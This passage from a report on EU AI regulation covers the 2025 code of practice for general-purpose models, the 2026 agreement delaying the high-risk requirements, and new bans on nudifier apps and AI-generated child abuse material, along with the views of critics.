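The rules on general-purpose models have held up fairly well. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, and most of the large developers signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, but Meta refused. The code fills in much of what the law left vague, so much of the regulation now happens through the instrument the three governments preferred, but with legal duties and fines behind it.

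The high-risk tier caused far less trouble in December 2023 but has fared worse since. Its main requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of simplifications, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The Council of the EU's note of 22 June 2026, *Progetto di regolamento del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio*, put the text to the governments for final adoption.

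The agreement also changed the substance of the Act. It added bans on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people, and on the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. According to *Parliament and the Council reach agreement on the amendment* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026), Parliament had asked for the ban on nudifiers, and Germany won an exemption from the Act for machinery manufacturers. These manufacturers will still have to meet safety requirements for AI under the EU's separate machinery regulation, which the same package amends.

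In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, the European Commission presented all this as help for business that would preserve the law's benefits for safety and fundamental rights. L'Indipendente argued instead, in *L'Ai Act ancora non c'è, ma Bruxelles ha già allentato le norme* (2026), that Brussels was loosening rules before they had taken effect. That criticism was fair for the high-risk tier, but the headline's claim that "the AI Act isn't here yet" went too far, since the original bans had applied for more than a year and the duties for general-purpose models for nine months.

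There was a practical case for the delay, because a company cannot easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay mostly hurts the people the high-risk rules were meant to protect. For example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants gets another sixteen months before the Act requires it to tell applicants that it does so.
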